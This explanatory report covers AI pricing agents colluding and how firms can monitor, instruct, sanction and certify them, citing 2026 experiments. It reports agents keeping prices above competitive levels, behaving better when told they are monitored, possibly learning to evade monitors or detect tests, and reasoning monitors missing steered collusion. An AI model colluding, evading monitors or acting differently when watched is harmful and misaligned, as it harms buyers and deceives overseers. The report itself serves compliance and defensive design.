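The US Department of Justice asks whether a company's compliance staff are involved in deploying AI, whether they understand the tools, and how quickly the company can detect and correct a bad decision. A company can answer these questions only if it keeps the agent's messages, inputs, quotes and instructions, along with the exact version of the model.

Reid and colleagues suggest reviewing the agent's written reasoning as well as its messages. The reasoning may contain an open plan to collude, but the absence of such a plan proves little. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and found that even the one whose reasoning best matched its pricing kept prices above the competitive level. They concluded that monitoring the reasoning is not enough on its own.

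A company can also make violations harder to find by teaching its staff or agents to avoid suspicious words. The Justice Department asks whether training on such words aims to detect and deter violations or to hide them. Reid and colleagues warn against training an agent to pass the monitor, because the agent may learn to collude in some other way.

For these reasons an audit should test what the agent does. The CMA says a traditional audit may not be enough for a language model and suggests "linguistic stress testing prompts". A could run the agent in the same simulated market with instructions to "maximise profit", "protect our margin" and "avoid a price war", then compare its quotes to see whether the wording changes them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, DeepSeek-V3.1 charged significantly more under one profit-seeking instruction than under another.

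Reid and colleagues also propose testing the agent by telling it in some runs that someone is monitoring it and in others that nobody is. If A's agent quotes $70 when it expects monitoring and $80 when it does not, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Human approval gives the firm a chance to stop a bad decision. Reid and colleagues recommend it before an agent makes a high-value or irreversible commitment. But staff cannot examine every price closely when an agent proposes hundreds of thousands of changes a week. A manager who approves $80 after reading B's message also gives prosecutors an individual to pursue. Requiring approval for every message to a competitor would be more useful, because there should be few of them.

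### Telling an agent not to collude

The easiest precaution is a sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids collusion, and the CMA suggests including such explicit constraints. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested such instructions in a market where two sellers set prices for 300 periods and could not exchange messages. Each unit cost $1, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the monopoly price was about $1.93.

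They used a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table shows the average price and then the profit index from the earlier experiments, where 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

| Instruction | Small DeepSeek model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 (0.44) | $1.55 (0.20) |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 (0.19) | $1.47 (0.00) |
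| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 (0.01) | $1.47 (0.00) |
| The same as the second row, with a warning about penalties | $1.96 (0.21) | $1.47 (0.00) |

The instruction worked perfectly on GPT-5.4 but backfired on the small model, which raised its prices and earned less. The small model's extra profit varied so much across the 20 runs that it may have been zero, so the paper goes too far in describing the model as colluding despite the instruction. Its pricing looks more like a mistake than collusion, although its customers paid nearly the monopoly price.

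Other tests gave mixed results. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid tacit collusion without explaining how, and in most pairings prices fell almost to cost, nearly 30 percent below the competitive level. Buyers would welcome that, but a seller might soon drop the instruction, since A, for example, could not pay its overheads if its agent quoted $61 for fasteners that cost $60.

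A firm should still include the instruction, because it takes almost no effort to add and is evidence that nobody wanted a cartel. But the firm should test the instruction on the model it uses, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### A written ban and a ladder of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with actual penalties. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, up to 100 units in total per round. The more they produced, the lower the price. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product. They could not exchange messages, but each saw the results of up to 30 previous rounds and kept its own notes.

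The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three of identical models and three mixed. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes:

- **No rule.** Each agent had only its instruction to maximise long-run profit.
- **A written ban.** A notice prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It added that someone might monitor the agents' decisions.
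- **Public sanctions.** A program looked for signs of coordination in the firms' production figures, such as simultaneous changes or heavy specialisation. It first issued a warning, then took 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Each round, both firms saw their own status and their rival's.

The researchers graded each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

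| Regime | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Public sanctions | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Grok's average grade improved from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's worsened from 2.93 to 3.60. The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

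A penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if its size times the chance of incurring it is at least the gain from colluding. Suppose such a firm earns an extra $5,000 a month by colluding to charge $80, and a monitor has a one in four chance of catching it that month. The penalty must then be at least $20,000. A written ban with no penalty doesn't change this calculation, so it works only if the firm's agent obeys instructions for their own sake.

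A similar idea may have failed in the certification experiment because the fines were small. The researchers had another copy of the small DeepSeek model fine the sellers, but told it to fine them as little as possible. The fines took about 4 percent of two sellers' profits, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64.

The results for public sanctions probably overstate their benefit, because the program punished concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to grade the runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that a firm could learn to avoid those signs and restrict its output in some other way. The program issued 427 fines in 90 runs, so the agents did not simply learn to comply. The experiment also did not test whether sanctions work when agents can write to each other.

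Firm A cannot create such a system alone. An online marketplace could, because it sees every seller's prices and can suspend sellers. It would have to keep each seller's confidential figures from the others, or the monitoring could become an unlawful information exchange. To monitor private quotes like those A and B send to C, the system's operator would first need access to both firms' records.

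### Certification before an agent may set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further and proposes that no reasoning agent should make market decisions until it has passed a behavioural test. Regulators would assume that such agents collude, and firms would have to show otherwise.

They offer another experiment as evidence that reading an agent's reasoning cannot replace such a test. They collected moments that led the small DeepSeek model towards higher or lower joint profits, and calculated how its internal activity differed between the two groups. By adding or subtracting this difference while the model was running, they moved its profit index from 0.01 to 0.78. Yet a second model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. Six other models did no better at detecting the change.

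The researchers do not set out a complete test, but they describe what it should involve:

- The test scenarios stay secret and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.
- The examiner measures prices and profits, and requires sensible pricing near the competitive level. An agent that loses money by charging too much does not pass.
- The agent faces copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
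- The certificate covers a fixed set of instructions. Extra instructions or further training make it void.

An agent might detect the test and behave better during it. The researchers compare this to the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only when they detected an inspection. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test.

One objection to certification is that firms replace their models often, and each replacement would need a new certificate. A large retailer can spread that cost over millions of sales, but a small fastener maker cannot. If certification kept small sellers from using agents, or out of the market, it could weaken the competition it is meant to protect. The researchers reply that regulators cannot rely on punishing collusion afterwards if it leaves no evidence. That is a good argument for testing widely used models,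 where one certificate could serve many firms, but a weaker one for testing every seller's set-up.

Another objection is that certification would distort competition by holding software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully match a rival's price. The researchers answer that the law tolerates price matching by people because they rarely sustain it without communicating, whereas agents can do so easily. The law also tolerates it because courts have struggled to find a remedy that does not dictate prices. Certification would offer one by keeping an agent out of the market until it prices competitively.

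One sentence was enough to make GPT-5.4 compete, so the evidence supports testing agents more than presuming that every reasoning agent colludes. The proposed test would miss the clearest violations unless the examiner let the agents communicate, because an agent that prices competitively when it can't communicate might still accept a deal offered by a rival.

### A specification for A's agents

A could combine these rules by giving its pricing agent no direct channel to B and having a separate agent buy from B. The table shows what the two agents together may send.

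| Information | To C's agent | To B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the current order | Yes, as an offer C can accept | Only for a purchase from B |
| Next month's price | Yes, if A will charge it whatever B does | No |
| Quantity and delivery date | Yes | Only for a purchase from B, in lots of 100 |
| Stock | Only whether A can fill C's order | No |
| B's prices | Only to answer a quote that C has mentioned | Only the price B asks for this purchase |
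| Other customers' names and orders | No | No |
| Free text | About this order only | No |

An employee approves each purchase from B before the request goes out. B will still learn that A needs 200 units, but not how many A has left or what A plans to charge for them.

Now suppose B's agent writes at 3:00 on Thursday morning, "B will quote $80 from Monday." A's system responds in six steps:

1. A filter intercepts the message before either of A's agents can read it. Only replies about an approved purchase, in the fixed fields, go through.
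2. The filter stores the original message, the time, A's current quote of $70 and the data behind that quote.
3. An ordinary program replies that A does not accept information about future prices and sets its own. It sends a copy to a named person at B.
4. The pricing agent continues to quote from A's records and public information.
5. The filter alerts A's lawyer. It does not alert the sales manager, who would otherwise know B's plan when next approving a price.
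6. The lawyer decides that day whether to report B.

The filter must also check messages from C, because a customer can pass on B's plans. It can let through "B has quoted $68, can you do better?", since C is asking for a lower price. It should hold "B will go to $80 if you do" for the lawyer to review.

If B's plan reaches the pricing agent anyway, A should restore the copy of the agent it saved before the message arrived, recalculate every quote given since then, and refund anything C has overpaid.

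### Liability that remains

A firm that follows all of these design rules can still break the law. If A's agent evades the filter and agrees with B's agent to charge $80, C can sue A in the United States, and the EU and UK authorities could probably fine A.

A's precautions would help most in a criminal case. American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what sentence to recommend. In civil cases, good precautions may help a company avoid a court-appointed monitor. But the US Department of Justice states that its list of questions has no legal force and gives companies no rights.

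Australian law makes a principal responsible for what its agent does within its actual or apparent authority, according to Lander & Rogers' *Competition law and agentic AI*. If courts apply this rule to software, a firm's private instruction to its agent not to discuss prices might not protect the firm, because its rival would see only an agent that appears to have the power to set them. The law firm notes that nobody has yet tested how Australia's cartel rules apply to AI agents.

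The specification also covers only A's agents. It does not stop A's sales director from calling B's, and it does not excuse A if the director agrees with B that both will use V's software to keep prices up.

A and B might follow the rules and still reach $80 by watching each other's public prices, which is normally lawful. C could protect itself by finding another supplier. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, adding a new seller lowered prices more than either a warning or a penalty based on expected damages.
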